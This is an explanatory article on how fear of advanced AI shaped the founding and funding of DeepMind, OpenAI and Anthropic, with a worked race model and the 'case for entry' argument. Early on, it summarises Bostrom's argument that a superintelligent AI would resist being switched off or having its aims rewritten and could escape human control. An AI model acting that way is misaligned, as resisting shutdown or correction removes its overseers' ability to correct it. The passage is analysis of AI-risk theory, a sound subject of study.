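# AI safety concern as a founding and fundraising narrative for frontier AI labs

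## Concern about advanced AI before OpenAI

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence were founded by people who said such systems could be catastrophic. A group including Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021 because, they said, they wanted a company that put safety first. Founders have cited the danger of AI when explaining why their company should exist, recruiting researchers, raising money and asking the public to trust them. A lab's *safety narrative* is its public account of itself as a response to the dangers of advanced AI, whether or not that account is sincere.

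A *frontier lab* is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though the labs define it differently. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

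That last definition leaves room for disagreement about whose values count. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, describe value alignment as the question of whether a system's programmed objective matches that of the relevant people "or humanity as a whole". Those two objectives can differ, since a system may do exactly what its owner wants and still harm everyone else. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, researchers in AI ethics, a field that studies present harms such as biased software, ask whose values and interests the objective represents.

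### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the donors

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety as a field to two writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He first wanted to speed up the arrival of machines smarter than people, but within a few years he turned to the problem of how humanity could survive them. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its early work was on "friendly AI", meaning AI that would not wipe out humanity in pursuing its goals.

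The institute's most useful convert was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped found Skype. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he came across one of Yudkowsky's essays in 2007, spent most of a year reading the rest, and then wrote to offer help. The two men talked for four hours in a Panera Bread in Millbrae, California. Tallinn's first check to the institute was for $5,000. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000, and the foundation of Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder, had given $1.6 million. Tallinn also gave nearly $200,000 to help start the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. The centre's staff studied climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons as well as AI. Tallinn welcomed the other subjects as "gateway drugs" that might lead respectable academics to AI, the subject he cared about.

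For some years the money did more to draw attention to the problem than to produce results. In a 2011 interview for the charity evaluator GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky asked Tallinn whether the institute had produced papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn replied that he knew little about its research, but he thought its main contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem, since the AI developers he spoke to were not necessarily aware of it. Some of the people who did become aware of it later ran labs. Dario Amodei, a future co-founder of Anthropic, discussed strategy with MIRI in 2013, and Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*.

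Bostrom, a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the worry its academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Reduced to its steps, his argument runs like this:

1. Human intelligence is probably not the upper limit. A machine could become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly every intellectual task.
2. A machine about as able as its designers could help to design its successor. The climb from human level to superintelligence might then be very quick, and the first system to complete it might have no rival strong enough to stop it.
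3. Intelligence does not bring good values with it. A very capable system could have almost any goal, including a silly one.
4. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach after someone has switched the system off or rewritten its aims. An AI built only to make paper clips would therefore have reason to resist its operators, and a use for the atoms in their bodies.
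5. So people would need to get the goal right before the system outgrew their control, because they might have no chance to correct it afterwards.

Concern about advanced AI is much less urgent if machines improve gradually, because developers can find their mistakes while the mistakes are still small. But the argument for concern did not require superintelligence to be close. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) cites a survey of AI experts from 2012 and 2013 whose median answers gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Critics thought this was too distant to plan for, or complained that concern about it drew attention away from harms already under way.

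Pueyo's own objection is more fundamental. Bostrom and most of those who followed him imagined a hostile superintelligence as the product of bad programming, or less often of some illicit group, and so treated the danger as a technical problem. Pueyo supposes that engineers have solved that problem and asks what competition among firms would do with the result. He concludes that the market would favor the systems that made their firms grow fastest, whatever anyone had intended, with ruinous effects on people and the environment. This is a thought experiment that assumes very weak regulation, and it proves nothing about real companies. But the distinction matters for much of what followed, because founding a company is a sensible response if the danger comes from faulty engineering that a careful enough team could fix, but makes the danger worse if it comes from competition.

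### DeepMind and its backers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when most researchers avoided talk of general intelligence. Their plan, as Jonathan Levin described it in a Stanford GSB interview with Hassabis (2026), was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Unlike earlier ambitious AI projects, DeepMind had founders who also thought success might be dangerous. Legg ranked AI as his number one risk for the century in a 2011 exchange on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had started.

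Hassabis hoped to gather the best AI developers on a single team, sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project, according to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Presumably, a lab with no close rival could slow down if something looked wrong. But the plan required every other talented group to stay out, and nothing obliged them to. Hassabis has since given up the idea. According to a summary of Mallaby's interview on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, he now regards safety as a collective problem that only governments can solve.

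DeepMind, which was trying to build superintelligence, found its first major backer through people who were warning about AI. Thiel paid for an annual conference that Yudkowsky hosted on the promise and danger of superintelligence. According to LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel there and won his support.

Thiel's reasons for investing in DeepMind seem to have had little to do with safety. The *Book review* relates Mallaby's account that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because almost nobody else would, and that he had stopped by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. LittleSis also lists the venture firm Horizons Ventures and the entrepreneur Scott Banister among DeepMind's early owners.

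Tallinn gave safety as his motive. He told Semafor in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". If a company was going to raise the funds anyway, he thought it better that some of its shareholders worry about the consequences. This may have achieved little at DeepMind. In a comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn wrote that he had missed the first round of investment, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. He had more access than that stake suggests, since SCAI's conference biography, *Jaan Tallinn*, describes him as a former investor director of DeepMind. But by 2023, according to Semafor's headline, he thought he had failed.

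Musk invested in DeepMind after a conversation with Hassabis in 2012. Musk said a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if civilization on Earth collapsed, and Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, writes that Musk fell silent for almost a minute and soon afterwards put $5 million into the company to monitor it. Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, reported that Musk gave CNBC the same reason in June 2014. He said of his AI investments, "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on", and denied that he was seeking a return. Musk and Tallinn both gave their explanations after they had invested. These explanations are consistent with what the two men did elsewhere, but an investor who also hoped for profit would have had no reason to say so.

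### The sale to Google and the ethics board

Musk had invested in DeepMind to watch it, but this gave him little control over it. A few weeks after his talk with Hassabis, he described the company to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and the *Book review* suggests that his boasting about the investment may have helped prompt Google's interest. When Musk learned at the end of 2013 that Google meant to buy DeepMind, he had already quarreled with Page over whether it would matter if machines replaced people. He and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the deal but failed, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014, for more than $400 million according to LittleSis.

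Hassabis was not eager to join Google, but he was tired of raising money and needed computing power that Google could credibly promise. Facebook had offered more, but according to Mallaby, Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Accounts conflict on whether Musk's offer or Google's would have left DeepMind more independent. Soon after the sale, DeepMind was spending $260 million a year on staff, according to Mallaby, as quoted by Blockworks. That was far more than Hassabis could have raised on his own.

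DeepMind's leaders had also wanted a check on their new owner. Suleyman pushed hardest for an ethics and safety board, and Page agreed to create one, with Musk as a member. The board met once, at Musk's company SpaceX. Those present included Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman.

The board was the first formal safety body at a leading AI lab, but it never held a second meeting, and the participants disagree about what went wrong. According to Isaacson, Musk came away thinking the board was worthless. Hassabis felt betrayed. He had believed that Musk and Hoffman were listening to DeepMind's plans in good faith, and he thought they then used what they heard to help set up a competitor, OpenAI. Both complaints may be fair. Google had created the board and could let it lapse, so the board was never going to restrain Google for long, and its members included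 future rivals, which gave DeepMind a reason not to confide in it.

### Puerto Rico

While DeepMind was becoming part of Google, better-known people began to share the concern about advanced AI. Musk read *Superintelligence* and in August 2014 urged his Twitter followers to read it too, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* reported the remark that autumn. Most academic AI researchers still found such talk embarrassing.

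The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn founded in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, set out to bring the two sides together. It held a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in early January 2015. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk attended, as did all three founders of DeepMind, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who co-founded OpenAI later that year.

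The meeting produced a mildly worded open letter. The signatories said that AI was making steady progress and had huge potential benefits, and they recommended more research on making it robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." An attached research agenda covered topics from unemployment and autonomous weapons to the long-term problem of keeping control of very capable systems. The signatories did not ask any lab to slow down, which helps to explain why the list was so long and included Stephen Hawking, Musk, Russell and DeepMind's founders. Even a researcher who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could sign in good faith. The signatures are therefore poor evidence that the field had accepted Bostrom's argument, but they do show that scientists could now say in public that AI safety deserved study without much risk to their reputations.

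Days later Musk pledged $10 million to the institute for research grants, more than four times what Tallinn and Thiel's foundation together had given MIRI by 2018. In July 2015 the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, most of them at universities. The largest grant went to a center for AI strategy under Bostrom.

The grants were a very large sum to the people who had been worrying about advanced AI since 2000, but they equaled only about two weeks' pay for DeepMind's staff at the rate Google would soon be paying. They funded papers and gave the recipients no say over what DeepMind built. In early 2015, DeepMind was the strongest lab working on general AI, and it belonged to Google, whose co-founder did not share the donors' fears.

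## The argument for building a technology one fears

In early 2015, people who feared advanced AI and distrusted Google could pay for research, as Musk and Tallinn were doing, or press governments to act. They could also build the technology themselves, which sounds like the last thing a frightened person should do. The *case for entry* is the argument that a careful developer should build dangerous AI because less careful ones will build it anyway. It has four premises and a conclusion:

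1. Nobody can stop the development of very capable AI.
2. Whoever builds it first will have great influence over how things turn out.
3. The developer now in the lead is careless, or nobody should trust it with that influence.
4. We would be more careful, or more trustworthy.
5. So we should build it.

The premises of the case for entry do not quite establish its conclusion, because they leave out the possibility that one more competitor makes every lab hurry. Much of the dispute over the case is about how much harm that does.

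### From Google to authoritarian states

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk about AI. The email became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman, and the newsletter Internal Tech Emails reprinted it in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and wrote, "I think the answer is almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he added, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email covers the first three premises, although Altman did not say what was wrong with Google. He may not have needed to, since Musk had already quarreled with Page and tried to block the sale of DeepMind.

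Altman supported the fourth premise with a plan. Y Combinator might start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and hire many of the top 50 or so researchers. The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, the staff would earn startup-like pay if it worked, and the project would "aggressively support all regulation". The email contains promises about ownership and conduct, but nothing about how to make an AI system safe. Musk replied within two hours that it was "probably worth a conversation".

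Eight years later, Anthropic made a longer and more guarded version of the argument in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and more computing power had made models predictably more capable. Anthropic's first premise was that this would continue. The company wrote that it might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for what it expected. Without naming a careless leader, it warned that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems, and said that safety research needed an institution able to "work with large models and prioritize safety".

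Altman's project was supposed to build the technology first. Anthropic wanted to be close enough to the front to study the most capable models, which it might be able to do from second place.

Anthropic has restated the argument several times this year. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have, calls the company's position "peculiar" and its strategy "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-minded developers at the frontier. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has put more weight on geopolitics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to "authoritarian powers". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both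 infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not be first.

The dangerous rival was Google in 2015, unnamed competitors in 2023 and authoritarian governments in 2026. This shift need not be a sign of bad faith, because the field did change. But it makes the argument very durable, because if one rival reforms or falls behind, another can nearly always take its place in the third premise.

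### What entry has to achieve

In the November essay, Amodei argued that by operating carefully, Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leading lab would run a 20% risk of catastrophe if left alone. A more careful newcomer would run a 10% risk and has a 30% chance of building the technology first. If the newcomer enters and nobody changes their behavior, the risk is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%, which is 3 percentage points lower than if it stays out.

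But people will probably change their behavior. The leader now has a rival and may cut its testing short, and the newcomer may do the same to keep up. Entry helps only if this haste adds less than 3 points to the overall risk. If it adds 4, the newcomer has increased the overall risk, even though it is twice as careful as the leader.

In general, entry lowers the risk when

*w*(*p*₀ − *p*₁) > *d*

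where *p*₀ is the probability of catastrophe if the leader builds the technology without a competitor, *p*₁ is the probability of catastrophe if the entrant builds it first (leaving haste aside), *w* is the probability that the entrant does build it first, and *d* is the amount that haste adds to the overall probability of catastrophe.

The left side can easily be small. If the newcomer's chance of winning is 5% instead of 30%, its care is worth half a percentage point. If the chance is 30% but the newcomer's true risk is 18% rather than the 10% it believes, its care is worth 0.6 points. The newcomer can raise *w* by moving faster, but this tends to raise *d* as well.

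### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published nineteen months before Altman's email, presents a mathematical model of how such haste arises. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

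A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing its own level of safety while the others kept theirs.

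In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also takes on an extra risk of ε in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at total safety if that figure is above 1. Adding teams lowers *s*, because a team that will probably lose risks little by being reckless.

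Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the cases in which each team knows only its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. Putting µ = 2 and *e* = 1 into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

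Adding teams increases the danger in every row of the table, and the danger is always lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. The second result surprised Armstrong and colleagues, but it makes sense because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its closest rival is just behind has a reason to cut corners. Frontier labs now publish their models' test scores, so the real industry is probably closer to the bottom row than the top.

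Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the formulas give a 3% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five. The paper suggests that this exception would seldom be useful. It recommends reducing enmity and encouraging groups to merge, which is more or less the opposite of founding a new lab.

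The model does not refute the case for entry, though. All its teams have the same preferences, so no team is more conscientious than another, and the fourth premise goes untested. Two other simplifications, made for clarity, are that enmity is equal between all teams and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The model does show that a team's carefulness may depend on its rivals. A newcomer that would run a 10% risk if left in peace might run a much larger one in a close race, so *p*₁ in the illustrative example is not a fixed trait of the newcomer.

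### Whether anyone can stop AI, and whether being first matters

The claim that nobody can stop AI could mean that no single lab could stop it by staying out, which is almost certainly true. It could also mean that governments acting together could not stop it, which is much less certain. A founder deciding whether to start a company may need only the first, weaker claim. But founders of a well-funded lab could also use their influence to seek an agreement to stop.

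In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the US is serious, and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China's government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

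Amodei's own proposals make the premise seem less like a fact outside human control. His September plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies to limit the pace of progress, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He can consistently believe that an agreement to slow down is possible and an agreement to stop is not, since the first is presumably easier to reach. Still, if governments can set the pace, how soon AI arrives is partly a political choice. Amodei's explanation for why a pause "made little sense" in 2023 is that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, so there was little to do with the extra time. He does not say that a pause was impossible.

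Some also suspect that talk of inevitability helps bring AI about. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared essays that Altman and Amodei published in late 2024 and found that both men presented AGI as the next stage of history, treated their own firms as indispensable to it, and hardly mentioned other futures. Barkett draws on sociologists who study how the promise of a technology attracts the money, talent and legitimacy that make it more likely to arrive. Two essays are a small sample, and a belief that is convenient for a company can still be true. By November 2026, Amodei was at least giving reasons against a pause.

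The second premise, that the first builder shapes the outcome, comes from Bostrom's argument that the first superintelligence might have no rival able to stop it. The premise is weaker if several developers reach similar capabilities within months of one another, and Amodei himself now assumes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". In that world, a new developer adds another source of accidents without replacing the leader.

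If both illustrative labs build the technology and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. That is 8 points worse than the leader alone, even if neither lab rushes. For its entry to help, the newcomer would have to bring the leader's risk down from 20% to below about 11%. This is why so much of Anthropic's later argument concerns its influence on other companies.

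### Who judges the entrant

Altman did not offer evidence in 2015 that Google was careless. OpenAI's founders started the lab because they did not trust Google with AGI, but less than two years later they were unsure that they could trust one another with it. In September 2017, during negotiations over a new corporate structure, Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and fellow co-founder Greg Brockman. According to the email in Internal Tech Emails, Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", but thought the proposed structure gave Musk himself a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

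This is a general problem with the fourth premise, because every entrant judges its own carefulness. Suppose ten groups consider starting a lab, and each makes an honest but imprecise estimate of how careful it would be. The groups that go ahead will tend to be the ones that guessed too high. The result can be a field of labs that each sincerely believe they are safer than the rest.

Incentives also make self-assessment harder. In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak complained that the company had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He thought that if Anthropic expected to resist that pressure, it owed readers an extended explanation. Some people who might once have vouched for the company no longer do. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports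 an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it.

Even for a lab with excellent intentions, the case for entry depends on its care changing the outcome. In the optimistic scenarios in *Core views*, existing methods are already nearly good enough to align advanced AI, so a careless lab would probably be fine too. In the pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and even a careful lab would fail. In both cases *p*₀ and *p*₁ are close together, and the newcomer gains little by winning. The case for entry is strongest in the intermediate scenarios, where alignment is hard but can be solved with effort. Anthropic also expected its research to matter most in those scenarios, though it did not claim to know that this was the actual situation.

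Amodei now sounds more confident, writing that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The objection seems fair for the opening of Amodei's essay, where he lists what careful developers can do and more or less assumes this would be enough.

### Whether entry speeds up the race

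OpenAI's early history partly supports the idea that entrants cause the race they fear. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI launched, Musk emailed his co-founders that it needed to achieve "something significant in the next 6 to 9 months". He was worried about DeepMind's progress and wanted to impress potential recruits. In 2019 several of the people who later founded Anthropic worked out scaling laws, which let developers predict how much better a larger model will be. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model. Through this work, people who worried about safety showed the whole industry how to make faster progress.

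Anthropic tried to be more cautious. It left most of its capabilities research unpublished, and after training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it. According to Singh's *Anthropic* (2026), the founders feared that a release would start a race, but OpenAI started one anyway with ChatGPT. Anthropic began deploying Claude after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

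This episode supports Anthropic's belief that others would go ahead without it, and a defender of entry can say it shows how little one lab achieves by holding back. But it also counts against OpenAI's original reason for existing, because OpenAI was the careful entrant of 2015, which Altman had proposed as a better choice than Google. Nobody knows how quickly Google would have moved without OpenAI, so nobody can put a number on *d*.

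Anthropic no longer has much of a claim to be trailing its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's filing to sell shares to the public that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. By his account, the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and it would admit outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the rest of the industry did. A month later Amodei went somewhat further and announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland and his colleagues estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

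That estimate is awkward for both sides. If delaying a leading lab's next model by six weeks gives the world only a few extra days, unilateral restraint looks nearly useless, as supporters of entry have long said. The estimate might also mean that one extra lab speeds up AI development only a little. The comparison is loose, however, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, while a new competitor can change what its rivals do for years.

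Anthropic has admitted since 2023 that safety-motivated research could hasten the deployment of dangerous systems. Its main answer is that the research is worth the risk and requires frontier models. *Core views* gives four reasons. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to study how problems and remedies change as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, proving it will probably require large models. A footnote adds that paid API access to another company's model is not enough, because researchers have to retrain models and examine their inner workings.

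The claim that safety research needs frontier models is a good argument for giving safety researchers full access to them, but a weaker one for starting another company to build them. The embedded evaluators that Amodei now wants at every lab would have employee-like access, though their job would mainly be to check safety rather than invent new methods. Some of the research also doesn't need a frontier model. Anthropic planned to study traits such as deception by training them into small models.

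Timing is also a problem for this argument. Amodei compares studying the alignment risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and he calls today's models an almost endless source of insight. If he is right, much of the scientific benefit of being at the frontier came years after Anthropic entered, but its entry may have hastened AI development from the start.

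The second reply is that a careful lab changes how the others behave, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This mechanism is plausible and partly answers Matuschak, who had asked why other labs would pay attention. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he does not say which practices spread this way or how much safer they made anyone. He also concedes that the leader has the most influence and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

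Governments also listen to frontier labs. Amodei has used this access to propose testing, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve AI, and the White House has backed steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Outsiders can also propose laws, but they cannot show officials what an unreleased model does. In 2023 Anthropic said that if alignment proved unsolvable, its role would be to supply the evidence and "sound the alarm". Amodei still says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Such a warning would be hard to dismiss because the company would stand to lose its business by giving it, but that risk would also tempt the company to wait for better evidence.

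## Elon Musk and the creation of OpenAI

When Altman proposed his "Manhattan Project for AI" in May 2015, Musk was already one of the best-known people warning about the technology. In an August 2014 tweet, he compared AI to nuclear weapons. That October, according to the online history *Neuron Makers*, he spoke at MIT and likened building AI to summoning a demon. Fortune (2017) later quoted him calling AI the "biggest existential threat" to humankind.

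Musk added little to the argument. Bostrom had hedged almost every step with an "if", and *Neuron Makers* complains that in Musk's version "the argument lost its footnotes and kept its fear". Many AI researchers found this maddening. But Musk had a huge audience and a lot of money. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each, so Musk's $10 million gift for research could have paid for both for five years.

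In May 2015, according to Isaacson, Musk met one-on-one with President Barack Obama, explained the danger of AI, and suggested regulating it. Musk came away thinking that Obama understood the problem but would not do anything about it.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk and Page had been friends for more than a decade, and Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto. Accounts of their quarrel agree that Musk feared machines would replace people, and that Page was not much troubled by the idea and called Musk a "speciesist", meaning someone biased in favor of his own species. The accounts differ on when this happened and what it led to.

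Isaacson places the argument at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. He writes that Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence or even consciousness, since this would simply be the next stage of evolution. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) interviewed two of the guests for *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the AI race, and date the party to July 2015. In their account, Musk and Page argued beside a fire pit while others gathered to listen. Page predicted that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win, and Musk said that in that case humanity was doomed.

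When Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, he also gave 2015 as the date, Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he told the jury. His version of Page's opinion was also harsher. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had replied this would be fine as long as the AI survived.

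None of these accounts includes Page's own version. Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* gives their substance some support. It describes Page making a "passionate" case that digital life is a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, according to a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Tegmark is not neutral, since Musk funded his institute. Only Musk claims that Page would be content for digital life to kill everyone, which goes well beyond the view Tegmark describes.

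The date matters because Musk has made the insult OpenAI's founding story. If Page said it in 2013, it came about two years before the lab, and if he said it in July 2015, Musk had already agreed to the lab's outline in June. So on either date the insult probably wasn't the immediate cause of OpenAI's founding, though it may well have hardened Musk's attitude. The two men may also have had the argument more than once, since Isaacson writes that Musk raised the subject almost obsessively during late-night conversations.

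Accounts also differ on how Musk's friendship with Page ended. Metz and colleagues write that the two stopped speaking soon after the party. But in a November 2023 interview covered by Fortune (2023), Musk said that the friendship broke "over OpenAI", and that the key moment was his recruitment of Ilya Sutskever from Google. He also gave a less personal reason for his alarm, that Google had bought DeepMind, employed perhaps two-thirds of the world's AI researchers, had almost unlimited money, and was run by a man who he thought did not care about safety.

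### Altman's plan

Altman had been warning about AI too, though to a much smaller audience. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, published on February 25, 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more likely to happen but would probably leave survivors. In a second post, he called for governments to regulate the technology.

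On June 24, a month after his first email to Musk about a lab, Altman sent him a fuller plan, which is included in Tech Emails' collection of trial exhibits. Altman wanted the lab to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He thought it was safest to spread the power of AI among many people, and added that safety in general "should be a first-class requirement". The lab would start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

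Altman did not explain what a first-class safety requirement would involve, but he suggested two sensible checks on the staff. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator's startups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built, and the person running the team would probably not sit on the governing group. In November he also proposed that the lab should need the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. But all these safeguards relied on the good judgment of the five entrepreneurs at the top, because the plan included no check on them.

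Altman also suggested holding back a public letter on regulation until the lab was under way, and then releasing it with a note that, now they were doing this, he had been thinking about "what sort of constraints the world needs". He gave no reason for the delay. A letter from someone who was building AI might have been more persuasive than another blog post, and it would have made the new lab look responsible. Waiting would also have given the lab time to get started before anyone discussed rules for it. Four months earlier Altman had written that the technology might end humanity, so the delay was odd unless he thought the lab would do more good than the letter.

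The plan required very little work from Musk. Altman hoped he would visit about once a month, but said that public support alone "would still probably be really helpful for recruiting". Musk replied that night, "Agree on all".

Metz and colleagues date the only meeting of DeepMind's ethics board to August 14, 2015. If they are right, Musk hosted DeepMind's leaders at SpaceX for it seven weeks after agreeing to help govern a rival lab. This timing gives some support to Hassabis's complaint that Musk was not there in good faith. It also conflicts with Isaacson's account, in which Musk started looking for ways to counter Google because the meeting had been worthless.

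### From the dinner to the launch

That summer Musk and Altman had dinner with several AI researchers. Metz and colleagues place it at the Rosewood hotel in Silicon Valley, while Isaacson places it in Palo Alto. According to Isaacson, the diners discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many competing systems would keep one another in check. This was Musk's reason for making OpenAI's code public. Altman had already favored spreading AI widely in his June email, so the dinner probably confirmed the plan more than it created it.

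Altman and Greg Brockman then tried to assemble a team. At the 2026 trial, Brockman described a 2015 outing to Napa where they talked to ten people they hoped to hire, including Sutskever, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. On December 11, 2015, the founders announced OpenAI, with $1 billion in promised funding and Musk and Altman as co-chairs.

Musk's fame brought the lab immediate attention. Three days after the launch, Fortune published Lashinsky (2015), *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, with a headline that named two donors and no scientists. The coverage was not always accurate. In March 2017, Fortune called OpenAI an "ethics think tank" to which Musk had given millions because of his fears, but OpenAI was by then trying to build AGI, and Altman had told Musk from the start that he wanted to build it first.

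Musk's involvement attracted some candidates and put off others. Sutskever testified that he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur, according to Fortune (2026), and on launch day Musk offered to telephone anyone who was still undecided. But when Musk's lawyer asked Brockman whether he had used Musk to attract talent, Brockman replied that Musk was "very polarizing" and that some candidates "were turned off". Sutskever joined despite his own doubts. In a text message from November 2015, which OpenAI's lawyers showed the jury, he predicted that the work would become very stressful and that because Musk would be paying for it, "it will be hard to stop".

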